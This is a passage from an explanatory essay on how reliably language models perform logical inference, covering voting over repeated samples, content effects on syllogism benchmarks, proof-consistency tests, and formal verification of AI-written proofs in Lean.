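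Each move in the puzzle was handled in a fresh request to a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. The request contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model gave the next move and the resulting position. The software collected several answers to each request, accepted one when it had k more votes than any other, and included both its move and its position in the next request.

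To see how much voting helps, suppose that each answer is independently right with probability p and that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case.

1. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping every vote gives a mirror sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead.
2. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, and the mirror has k more wrong than right. The original is therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely.
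3. This ratio is the same for every such pair, so it is also the ratio between the two answers' chances of winning. One of them must eventually win, so the right answer's chance is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.95, the fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/19, so each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of about 19:

| Required lead | Chance of accepting a wrong step | Chance that 1,048,575 steps are all right |
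|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 6,860 | practically 0 |
| 5 | 1 in 2.5 million | 65% |
| 6 | 1 in 47 million | 98% |
| 7 | 1 in 894 million | 99.9% |

Reaching a seven-vote lead takes about eight votes per step on average. The lead needed for a given overall reliability grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains need only slightly more votes per step than short ones.

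In the experiment, a lead of three was enough because GPT-4.1-mini got only about one move in a thousand wrong when its answers were short. The software discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

### What voting cannot fix

Voting favours the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. The roses argument is invalid, so the model that gives "valid" a probability of 0.6 is right 40% of the time with a single sampled verdict. If a verdict needs a lead of seven votes to win, the right one wins only 5.5% of the time, and even less often if the required lead is larger.

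The effect of voting depends on how the errors are distributed. A model with an average accuracy of 95% might have a 95% chance of getting each step right on any attempt, in which case voting can make a long chain almost perfectly reliable. Or it might always get the same 5% of steps wrong, in which case voting doesn't help. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly distinguish slips, which vary between attempts, from gaps in knowledge, which cause the same mistake every time.

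Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves. The model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of shared errors. The researchers also suggest rewording the request between votes, and they warn that even one step with an unusually high error rate can ruin a long chain.

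The puzzle also suits voting unusually well. With the strategy fixed, each position has exactly one correct next move, so correct answers always match. A proof often has many valid next steps, most of them useless, and votes would be split among the good ones. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the plan in the prompt, and planning was InstructGPT's main weakness. They note that models most often suggest this same strategy when not given one, but leave voting on plans to future work.

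### Checking and trying again

A system can also check each step and retry until an answer passes. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why retries alone don't make a chain reliable. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a step, a checker rejects 60 and accepts 38 correct answers and 2 wrong ones. Then 2 of every 40 accepted answers are wrong, or 5%. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that some answer passes, but the first one to pass still has a 5% chance of being wrong.

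If an accepted error can never be undone, a chain of N steps can be guaranteed to succeed with probability 1 − δ only if the error rate among accepted steps is below

1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For a 100-step chain to be reliable 95% of the time, at most about 0.05% of accepted steps can be wrong, or one in 1,950. The checker in the example would have to let through about a hundred times fewer wrong steps. For 1,000 steps, the limit is ten times stricter. Liu and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case requirement, and a system that can repair accepted errors may succeed with a less accurate checker. Their experiments do not test these guarantees.

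Unlike retrying, voting can raise the limit on how long a reliable chain of inference can be, because it changes which answers the system accepts. A more accurate checker can also raise this limit, and a checker that never accepted a wrong step would remove it.

### Is redundancy a kind of structure?

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable computer from parts that sometimes fail at random. One of his methods runs three copies of a computation and takes the majority result. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For η = 5%, that is about 0.7%.

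The part that takes the majority vote can fail too, so the final output can't be more reliable than that part. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and taking the value that most of them carried. He showed that large enough bundles could make the whole machine as reliable as desired if failures were independent and each part's failure rate was below a certain threshold. Meyerson and colleagues had an easier problem in one respect, because they counted votes with ordinary software, which practically never miscounts.

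The comparison fails because redundancy can restore a correct computation only if one has already been specified. In von Neumann's machine, the designer has specified the correct output of every part, so redundancy only has to correct random failures. In a language model, voting removes the randomness of sampling and leaves the model's most common answer. That answer is valid only if the model itself favours valid steps, and Wu doubts that it does.

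Voting on its own therefore only improves the rate of valid steps. It can turn a modest tendency towards valid steps into near-certainty, but it can't create that tendency. If someone could show that a model answers correctly more than half the time on *every* step of some kind, and that its samples are independent, voting could make each of those steps as reliable as anyone wanted. That would be very close to a structural guarantee, with a remaining risk comparable to that of bit flips in a calculator. But an average score of 95%, or even 99.9%, does not establish this, because the condition must hold even for the steps the model handles worst.

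Splitting the task is a better candidate for structural change. Meyerson and colleagues' software kept an explicit record of the position and gave the model only the information it needed for each request, so errors in earlier text could not mislead it. This arguably reorganised the whole system under Wu's architectural definition, which covers how a system stores and transforms information, even though GPT-4.1-mini itself did not change.

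## What models' mistakes show about how they infer

Wu's other main argument is based on the kinds of mistakes language models make, not the number. If a model's verdict on an argument depends on how familiar or believable the wording is, swapping the nouns should change the verdict even when the logical form stays the same. The model should also accept fallacies whose conclusions sound right, such as the roses argument. Models have made both kinds of error, and Wu takes this as evidence that they do not reason from form. The more plausible the other explanations for these errors are, the weaker this evidence is. Newer models also make fewer of these errors.

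### Believable fallacies

People also judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. In a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people often accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) traces research on this content effect to that study. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues reported similar effects in language models in 2022.

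Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible combinations of premise types, and half of them have conclusions that are true in the real world. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; therefore some dogs are canines" is a fallacy with a true conclusion. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid but has a false one. The models either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. Two of them judged the following shares of the test arguments valid:

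| Model and method | Valid, true conclusion | Invalid, true conclusion | Valid, false conclusion | Invalid, false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct | 100% | 32.5% | 60.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, written reasoning | 98.7% | 13.4% | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct | 97.3% | 9.2% | 60.9% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, written reasoning | 95.3% | 0.9% | 92.5% | 0.1% |

When answering directly, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of the fallacies with true conclusions but 2% of those with false ones. A true conclusion raised its acceptance rate by 39 percentage points for valid arguments and 31 for invalid ones. The paper's measure of the content effect is the average of these two figures, 35 points. Written reasoning reduced the effect to under 10 points for Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to under 2 for Qwen3-14B.

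The same figures show that believability was not the main influence, even when the models answered directly. A model that judged arguments only by their conclusions would accept valid and invalid ones equally often. Qwen2.5-32B accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 67 points when the conclusion was true and 59 when it was false. So its verdicts depended more on logical form, or on a cue that correlates with form, than on belief. One such cue is the number of negative premises. No syllogism with two negative premises is valid, so a model can catch some fallacies by counting negatives.

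A content effect is good evidence that something other than form influences a model's verdicts, but it doesn't show that form has no influence. Wu attributes human content effects to fast, associative thinking that interferes with a real ability to reason deductively. These models improve when they write out their reasoning, which suggests that a similar explanation might work for them.

### Truth and validity inside the network

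Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the effect. At each layer, they calculated the network's average activity over the arguments the model judged valid and over those it judged invalid, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They found a second direction in the same way from single statements, such as "Some dogs are cats", that the model judged true or false.

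The validity and true–false directions were similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64 in the two models in the table. For two control concepts, such as whether a request is harmful, similarity with the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13. In some late layers, shifting the models' activity along the true–false direction reversed many of their verdicts on validity. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when the two directions were more similar.

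The researchers suggest that training data might cause this overlap. Most valid arguments in ordinary text have true premises, so the training data contains few valid arguments for absurd conclusions. They did not test this conjecture.

Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect but did not significantly change the similarity of the two directions. This matters for Wu's claim that the theory would be in trouble if future systems stopped making the predicted errors without any structural reorganisation, because Qwen3-14B with written reasoning almost stopped making this kind of error while one measure of its internal structure stayed about the same. However, the researchers measured activity only at the last token before the verdict. By then, the model had written out its reasoning and might have had little left to do except report the result.

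In another experiment, they added a correction to Qwen2.5-32B's activity that was meant to separate validity from truth. The content effect fell from 35 points to 7, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model was still wrong about almost a fifth of the arguments, though its errors had less to do with belief. A model with no content effect at all could therefore still judge validity poorly.

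### A competition on content effects

In 2026, SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing, included a task on separating form from content. In one example, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. The organisers supplied 960 English syllogisms for training. These were split almost evenly between valid and invalid, and between believable and unbelievable (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*). The official English test used 191 others (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026, *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*).

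The competition measured the content effect differently. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, give the formula. If VB is a system's accuracy on valid believable arguments, IU its accuracy on invalid unbelievable ones, and so on, then

content effect = (|VB − VU| + |IB − IU| + |VB − IB| + |VU − IU|) / 4

Only the first two gaps concern believability. The other two measure a general leaning towards "valid" or "invalid", so the name "content effect" can be misleading. Akinfaderin and Diallo tried having a language model extract the form of each training argument and a logic program check its validity. The extraction was often wrong, which usually made a valid argument look invalid. Accuracy was 50.5% on valid believable arguments, 53.9% on valid unbelievable ones, and 98.0% and 97.2% on the two invalid groups. Believability changed accuracy by only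 3.4 points for valid arguments and 0.8 for invalid ones, yet the official content effect was 26.

The measure is also sensitive to chance. Suppose a system has the same true accuracy *a* on all four groups, each with N arguments.

1. Its measured accuracy on one group varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 100√(a(1 − a)/N) percentage points.
2. The difference between two groups has a standard deviation √2 times as large.
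3. If the difference is roughly normally distributed, its average size, ignoring the sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected content effect is therefore about 200√(a(1 − a)/(πN)).

An unbiased system that is right 98% of the time will have an average content effect of 2.3 when each group has about 48 arguments. When Kartáč and colleagues compared the English entries with simulated unbiased systems, only four had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce.

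The best entries included both purely neural systems and systems with a symbolic component. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, trained a small neural network to classify arguments as valid or invalid. In Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A", and a program looked up whether the form was one of 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also combined a language model with a table of valid forms. Kartáč and colleagues had the small model Qwen3 4B translate arguments into logic for a theorem prover. The results on the English test were:

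| System | Symbolic component | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | none | 100% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | none | 98.4% | 2.1 |
| Abi Akl and colleagues, most accurate model | none | 93.2% | 9.6 |
| Muhamad and colleagues | table of valid forms | 100% | 0 |
| Fu and colleagues | table of valid forms | 100% | 0 |
| Kartáč and colleagues | theorem prover | 95.3% | 3.2 |

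At least nine of the 35 English entries were perfect. A symbolic component helped weaker models most. On 500 of the training arguments, Qwen3 4B was right 84% of the time alone and 96% with the prover, and its content effect fell from 14.7 to 2.3. It was right only 79% of the time when it judged the translated formulas itself, so it was better at translating than at inferring. Gemini 3 Flash had little room to improve. Its content effect of 2.1 is about what an unbiased system of the same accuracy would score under the formula, so it is not evidence of bias.

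Shaikh and colleagues' result shows that a trained neural network need not have content effects. They generated more than 20,000 training examples from all 256 traditional forms of the syllogism, using related nouns, unrelated nouns and nonsense words. They designed training penalties to discourage bias, but even a version trained without them got every English test argument right. This kind of data plausibly teaches a network to ignore content, because the nouns don't help it predict the answer.

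But 256 forms are few enough that a network could learn a separate verdict for each. It could then resemble the lookup table of arguments that logicians have checked, except that it also handles new nouns and wordings. Its accuracy was 89% on a harder test with 12 languages and added irrelevant premises. A perfect score on only 191 arguments also doesn't rule out occasional errors.

### When the answer key is wrong

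A perfect score also depends on the answer key. Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 errors on the 500 training arguments and attributed only two to the system. Ten came from wrong labels. For instance, the key marked this argument as invalid: all animals are flightless, all birds are animals, and therefore no birds are not flightless. The other nine came from ambiguities, such as whether "it is not true that any flower is a plant" means that no flower is a plant or only that some flowers are not. They found no plainly wrong labels in the English test set, but ambiguities accounted for six of the system's ten errors there.

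One supposed example of bias depends on such an ambiguity. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the argument "No bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; therefore some vehicles are bikes". The answer key lists this argument as invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues conclude that the model accepted it because the conclusion is true in the real world.

The competition used Aristotle's convention, under which "every bike is a vehicle" implies that there are bikes. The conclusion then follows from the second premise alone, so the model was right that it follows. In modern logic, "every bike is a vehicle" is true even if there are no bikes, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument of the same form about birds and explain that it is logically valid but isn't a proper syllogism, because one term appears in all three sentences. If the bike argument was in the test set, as seems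 likely, every system with a perfect score gave the wrong verdict on it.

### When formal logic sounds wrong

Content effects arise when form and belief pull in different directions. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, studied a related conflict, between what formal logic allows and what people would ordinarily accept. They wrote 20 problems for each of ten patterns of inference, with help from a language model, and logicians selected the final set. In four patterns, formal logic and everyday judgement agree. In the other six, they clash:

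- It is formally valid to go from "2 + 2 is not 5" to "if 2 + 2 is 5, a blue car is parked outside". In standard logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, and logicians call such a conditional vacuously true.
- In standard logics of obligation, anyone who has a duty to tell the truth also has a duty to "tell the truth or lie". This inference is valid but sounds absurd.
- "You may have cake or fruit; therefore, you may have cake" sounds fine but is invalid in the same logics, since the first sentence could be true because only fruit is allowed.

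The remaining three patterns also sound acceptable but are formally invalid. One of them is the inference from "it might be raining" to "it might not be raining".

The researchers compared four reasoning models with three ordinary ones. Where the two standards agreed, all four reasoning models were right every time across three runs. They accepted every instance of modus ponens and rejected every argument like "it is raining; therefore, it is raining and it is cold". On the vacuous conditionals, their answers matched everyday judgement only about 1% of the time.

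The table gives the share of answers that followed formal logic on the 120 problems where the standards conflict. The ordinary models also wrote out their steps.

| Model | No standard specified | Told to judge as in everyday life | Told to use formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 84% | 48% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 79% | 47% | 99% |
| Qwen3 Thinking (reasoning) | 72% | 24% | 99% |
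| Olmo 3.1 Think (reasoning) | 67% | 25% | 93% |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct | 34% | 28% | 92% |
| Qwen3 Instruct | 32% | 15% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 24% | 44% |

These results are evidence against the view that models judge arguments by how natural they sound. A conditional about arithmetic and a blue car sounds like nonsense, yet the reasoning models accepted nearly all such inferences. In one published example, Qwen3 Thinking rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q" and derived its answer from that. Ozeki and colleagues regard this preference for formal logic as a weakness because they want models that reason well in everyday conversation. For Wu's argument, it is evidence that an inference's form can outweigh its plausibility in a model's judgment.

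A defender of Wu could reply that the models may have memorised the pattern of vacuous truth, since it is a standard topic in logic textbooks. Even if they did, a model has to recognise the pattern in a new sentence before it can apply it, and applying a learned pattern to any suitable content is close to following a rule. The more serious limitation is that the problems are short and there are only 20 for each pattern. The experiment tests whether the models judge single steps by their form, not whether they would do so for every argument or throughout a long proof.

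The ordinary models' results suggest that some apparent failures come from how a model interprets the question. Qwen3 Instruct followed formal logic only 32% of the time when the prompt specified no standard, but 98% of the time when told to use it. It could evidently apply the formal rules, but it read the question differently without the instruction. "Does B follow from A?" is ambiguous in ordinary English, and some of the errors in older studies may have come from models taking such questions loosely. Llama 3.3 is an exception, reaching only 44% even with the instruction.

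Whether an inference is an error also depends on the logic used to judge it. When nobody specified a standard, the reasoning models accepted 59% of inferences like "it might be raining or snowing; therefore, it might be raining". Standard formal systems reject these inferences, but most people would accept them, and philosophers and linguists have not agreed on how to analyse them. The paper's labels for everyday judgement come from the literature in philosophy and linguistics and from the logicians' assessment, and the researchers say larger studies with human participants should test these labels.

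### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

A model can also make a mistake in its reasoning and still give the right answer. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 10,830 pieces of reasoning that ten language models wrote while deciding whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises. In every problem, the premises either proved the conclusion or contradicted it, so a coin toss would be right half the time.

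Their method has three steps:

1. A language model translates the premises, each step of the reasoning and the conclusion into formal logic.
2. A theorem prover checks whether each step follows from the premises, contradicts them, or does neither. To check that a step follows, it assumes that the premises are true and the step is false, and searches for a contradiction.
3. The method then looks for a set of correct steps that together prove or disprove the conclusion. If there is none, the written reasoning does not support the answer, even if the answer is right.

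GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both answered one problem correctly, but only GPT-4o's reasoning was valid. Two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's steps introduced information that the premises did not support, another contradicted the premises, and its correct steps were not enough to prove the conclusion. Grading only the final answers would have given both models full credit.

Across the whole collection, reasoning models, especially DeepSeek-R1, wrote more coherent arguments than general models, although their answers were about equally accurate. Accuracy scores can therefore miss both improvements and flaws in reasoning. Most of the method's failures came from translating ordinary language into logic. The translation was over 99% accurate for problems with simple sentences but less reliable for problems with more natural ones.

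The check can also miss invalid inferences, because it tests whether each step follows from the premises, not whether the model's stated reason supports it. Suppose the premises imply both that Rex is a dog and that Rex barks, and a model writes "Rex barks, so Rex is a dog". Both statements would pass, although the inference from one to the other is invalid. The check can still show that written reasoning fails to support an answer.

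### Steps that models write but reject

ProofGrid, a set of 15 proof tasks by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, checks the inferences themselves. In some tasks, a model must write a proof in a simple formal language or find the error in one, and in others it must restore missing parts. The statements have no everyday meaning, so their believability can neither help nor mislead the model. The program that checks written proofs ignores trivial deviations in notation and identifies the first real error.

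Models that score about the same when only their answers are graded can score very differently when they must give a proof. On MATH 500, a collection of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On one of ProofGrid's easier tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 94% and DeepSeek 3.1 49%. On a harder proof-writing task, OpenAI's o3 scored 22% and its smaller o4-mini 6%, even though o4-mini had scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. None of the 24 models solved the hardest tasks. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

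Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that leading models often planned a proof surprisingly well but made mistakes in carrying it out. This differs from the earlier finding that InstructGPT's main weakness was planning.

Models often reject their own faulty steps when shown them separately. This finding led Arkoudas and Batzoglou to develop an Epistemic Stability Index, which compares a model's behaviour on related tasks, such as using an inference in a proof and separately judging whether that inference is valid. Even the best models were highly unstable, including on tasks where they scored well.

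Whether a conclusion follows from given premises doesn't depend on the surrounding text. If a model uses an inference in the middle of a proof and rejects it elsewhere, something besides the premises and conclusion has affected at least one of those responses. The text of an unfinished proof might make a certain kind of line likely to come next, whether or not it follows. That would fit Wu's view, but the demands of writing a long proof might instead interfere with a sound ability to judge single steps. We could test these explanations by varying the length of the surrounding proof while keeping the inference the same. If interference is the cause, the model should be more consistent when the proofs are shorter.

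High stability would not prove that a model reasons validly either. A model that used the roses fallacy in its proofs and accepted it as a separate argument would be consistent but wrong both times. Like the content effect, the index can reveal a problem, but a good result does not show that the model applies sound rules.

Users can't reliably remove the remaining errors by accepting only answers with high stated confidence. Arkoudas and Batzoglou had models fill gaps in proofs about equations and asked for their confidence in each answer. Many models were badly overconfident.

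## What proof checkers guarantee and what they leave open

A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if each step follows by a stated rule. A sound checker rejects every invalid proof, whereas a model's stated confidence is a poor filter for them. If a language model proposes proofs and a sound checker filters them, every proof that passes is valid, however unreliable the model is.

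### Proposing and checking

Suppose each proof that a model proposes for some theorem has a 5% chance of being valid, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attempts include at least one valid proof is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

A proof checker discards the model's invalid attempts, so the user gets either a valid proof or nothing. The model's success rate affects how long the user waits, but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

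This depends on the checker being sound and not just good. The last column of the table shows what happens with a checker that wrongly accepts 1% of the invalid proofs it receives:

| Chance that an attempt is valid | Chance of a valid proof in 100 attempts | Invalid share of accepted proofs, sound checker | Invalid share of accepted proofs, 1% leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | 0% | 16% |
| 1% | 63% | 0% | 50% |
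| 0.1% | 10% | 0% | 91% |

A checker that accepts some invalid proofs does the most harm on hard problems, where almost everything the model submits is invalid. With a sound checker, a hard problem only makes the system less likely to find a proof.

Models often fail to find a proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open mathematical problems to an internal model, and that its October 2026 release of new results covered 372 of them, or about 9%. More attempts would help with some of the rest, but the 99.4% figure assumes that attempts are independent. If a proof needs an idea that the model never produces, every attempt will fail for the same reason. Failing to find a proof also doesn't show that a statement is false.

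### Lean and its kernel

Lean, the best-known proof checker among mathematicians, is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). A new proof can cite any of them.

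Here is the whale argument in Lean, with its proof in the last line:

```
theorem whales (Animal : Type)
    (Whale Mammal WarmBlooded : Animal → Prop)
    (h1 : ∀ x, Mammal x → WarmBlooded x)
    (h2 : ∀ x, Whale x → Mammal x) :
    ∀ x, Whale x → WarmBlooded x :=
  fun x hw => h1 x (h2 x hw)
```

The labels h1 and h2 stand for the premises "all mammals are warm-blooded" and "all whales are mammals", and ∀ means "for every". Lean treats a proof of "if P then Q" as a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. The last line therefore works as follows:

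1. Take any animal x and any proof, hw, that x is a whale.
2. Apply h2 to hw, which gives a proof that x is a mammal.
3. Apply h1 to that, which gives a proof that x is warm-blooded.

Lean checks that each function receives the kind of proof it requires. In step 3, h1 requires a proof that x is a mammal, which step 2 provides. The roses argument fails this check. Its second premise provides a flower that fades quickly, but the conclusion also requires a proof that this flower is a rose. The first premise shows only that every rose is a flower, so the argument cannot provide that proof.

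A fairly small program called the kernel makes Lean's final check. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including the programs that fill in details and search for proofs. Those programs can contain bugs without making Lean unsound, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. Likewise, a language model that writes Lean code can make mistakes without making Lean unsound, because the kernel applies the same checks whether the code came from a mathematician, a search program or a random token generator.

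### Masks, solvers and models that prove their answers

A proof checker inspects a proof after the model has written it. Another approach is to restrict what the model can write. In *Constraining Probability with Logic*, Yuan bases the case for this approach on softmax, the formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, including tokens that would make an inference invalid, because *e* raised to any power is positive. Yuan argues that validity requires ruling errors out, and that better training can only make them less likely. Yuan therefore proposes hard masking, in which software sets the probability of forbidden tokens to exactly zero before choosing the next token.

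Yuan is right that softmax alone provides no guarantee, but an error can be possible and still almost never happen. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the only valid one scores 50 points higher than all the others. The total probability of the invalid tokens is then about 100,000 × *e*⁻⁵⁰, or 2 in 10¹⁷. A system writing a billion tokens per second would take about 20 months, on average, to produce one invalid token. Stray particles may well make a calculator less reliable than that. Greedy decoding would never produce an invalid token in this example, because it always picks the most likely token.

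Softmax does not cause the more serious errors, which occur when the model gives an invalid token the *highest* score. Masking could prevent them, but only if the software can tell which tokens are invalid. It can easily enforce the form of an answer by masking everything except "valid" and "invalid", but a model that scores "valid" higher for the roses argument will still give the wrong verdict.

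To guarantee validity, the mask would have to allow only lines that follow from earlier ones by a sound rule, which is possible in a formal language with a fixed list of rules. The software would then apply the rules and the model would choose among the permitted steps, much like the program that writes proofs by picking sound rules at random, though the model would presumably choose better. In standard logic, no mask could permit exactly the conclusions that follow from the premises, because no algorithm can always decide whether a conclusion follows.

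Logic solvers carry out the deduction themselves, so the language model only has to translate the problem into formal logic.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's experiment on syllogisms shows that a translation can have the correct form but the wrong meaning. A language model translated each argument for a solver called Z3, which checked whether it was valid. When the model wrote freely, about 22% of its translations were unusable. Forcing its output to fit a fixed template reduced this to almost zero, but the solver's verdicts were right only 74.7% of the time. One argument began "There are no humans that are not made of glass", which means that all humans are made of glass. The model translated it as "no humans are made of glass". Z3 correctly found the translated argument invalid, but the original was valid under the competition's rules.

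A solver can still help if the system uses it selectively. Akinfaderin and Diallo had five language-model classifiers vote, and used Z3 only when the vote was three to two. Z3's answer replaced the majority's 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases, which raised overall accuracy from 93.4% to 94.3%.

A fourth approach trains the model to supply evidence for its own answers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and to give a proof of its answer that a separate program, the verifier, could check. For 84 and 36 the answer is 12, and a suitable proof is the equation 84 × 1 − 36 × 2 = 12. Any number that divides both 84 and 36 also divides the left side, and therefore 12, so no common divisor can be larger. The verifier only has to check that the equation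 holds and that 12 divides both numbers.

The verifier rejects wrong answers on every input, whatever the model does, although verifiers that use randomly chosen questions have a tiny chance of accepting one. The model's success in finding and proving answers is guaranteed only on average across inputs, so a user with an unusual question may get no verified answer.

### Formal proofs by AI in 2026

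Until recently, formal proofs were too laborious for most mathematics. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of code. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a team of AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's last theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November, Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. Researchers call this automated translation autoformalisation.

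Lean has also checked AI proofs of new theorems. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how long a wave can stay extremely focused. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), the models produced the final proof on 18 October and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day.

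On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it implies very precise estimates of how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as about 17 million lines of Lean with no comments. Alpöge did not publish a version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

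These proofs are strong evidence of capability. A kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step, and a model could not produce 17 million lines of correct code by luck. They are much weaker evidence of the models' reliability, because a finished proof contains no record of failed attempts. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that Alpöge's proof took months of repeated work with expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

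The guarantee also covers only the checked proofs, not the model that wrote them. OpenAI's October release consisted of 722 papers, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal mathematics at Imperial College London, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that OpenAI later retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. That is less than 1% of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code, though readers may yet find more errors. But nobody could have told from the success rate of the other papers that these three were wrong.

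### How mathematicians checked the Riemann proof

The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib certified the Riemann proof within about a day, although nobody could read the whole proof. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), follows four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the proof came out.

*Does the formal statement correctly express the Riemann hypothesis?* Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have tailored it to this proof. It states that every input where the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeros are well understood. It also excludes the input 1, where the ordinary function has no value. The statement takes up two lines, and experts in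 Lean and number theory had already examined it.

Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled without errors.

Lean code can redefine familiar terms, so a theorem called "RiemannHypothesis" might be about something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the intended statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independently written tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Sutherland also found that the Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

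Several independently written checkers accepted the exported proof as valid. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. The export contained only data, so any malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere with the checkers.

Some older versions of the checkers gave no verdict because they did not support one construction in the proof. A sound checker should fail this way, because it leaves some valid proofs unverified but never accepts a proof it cannot fully check.

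### Proofs that people judge by reading

On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after the post, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

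A reader who accepts a long written proof is relying on the rate at which careful readers catch mistakes. Referees are fallible in the way Hume described, and a second referee may miss the same gap as the first. When the company Axiom Math translated the proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. That proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no one had understood all of it.

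The errors were minor and fixable, however, and the theorem still held. A kernel rejects a proof with one bad step even if the repair is obvious, but experts who understand the main idea of a written proof can usually repair such a step. So an invalid line in a published paper is weaker evidence against its theorem than the strict definition of proof suggests.

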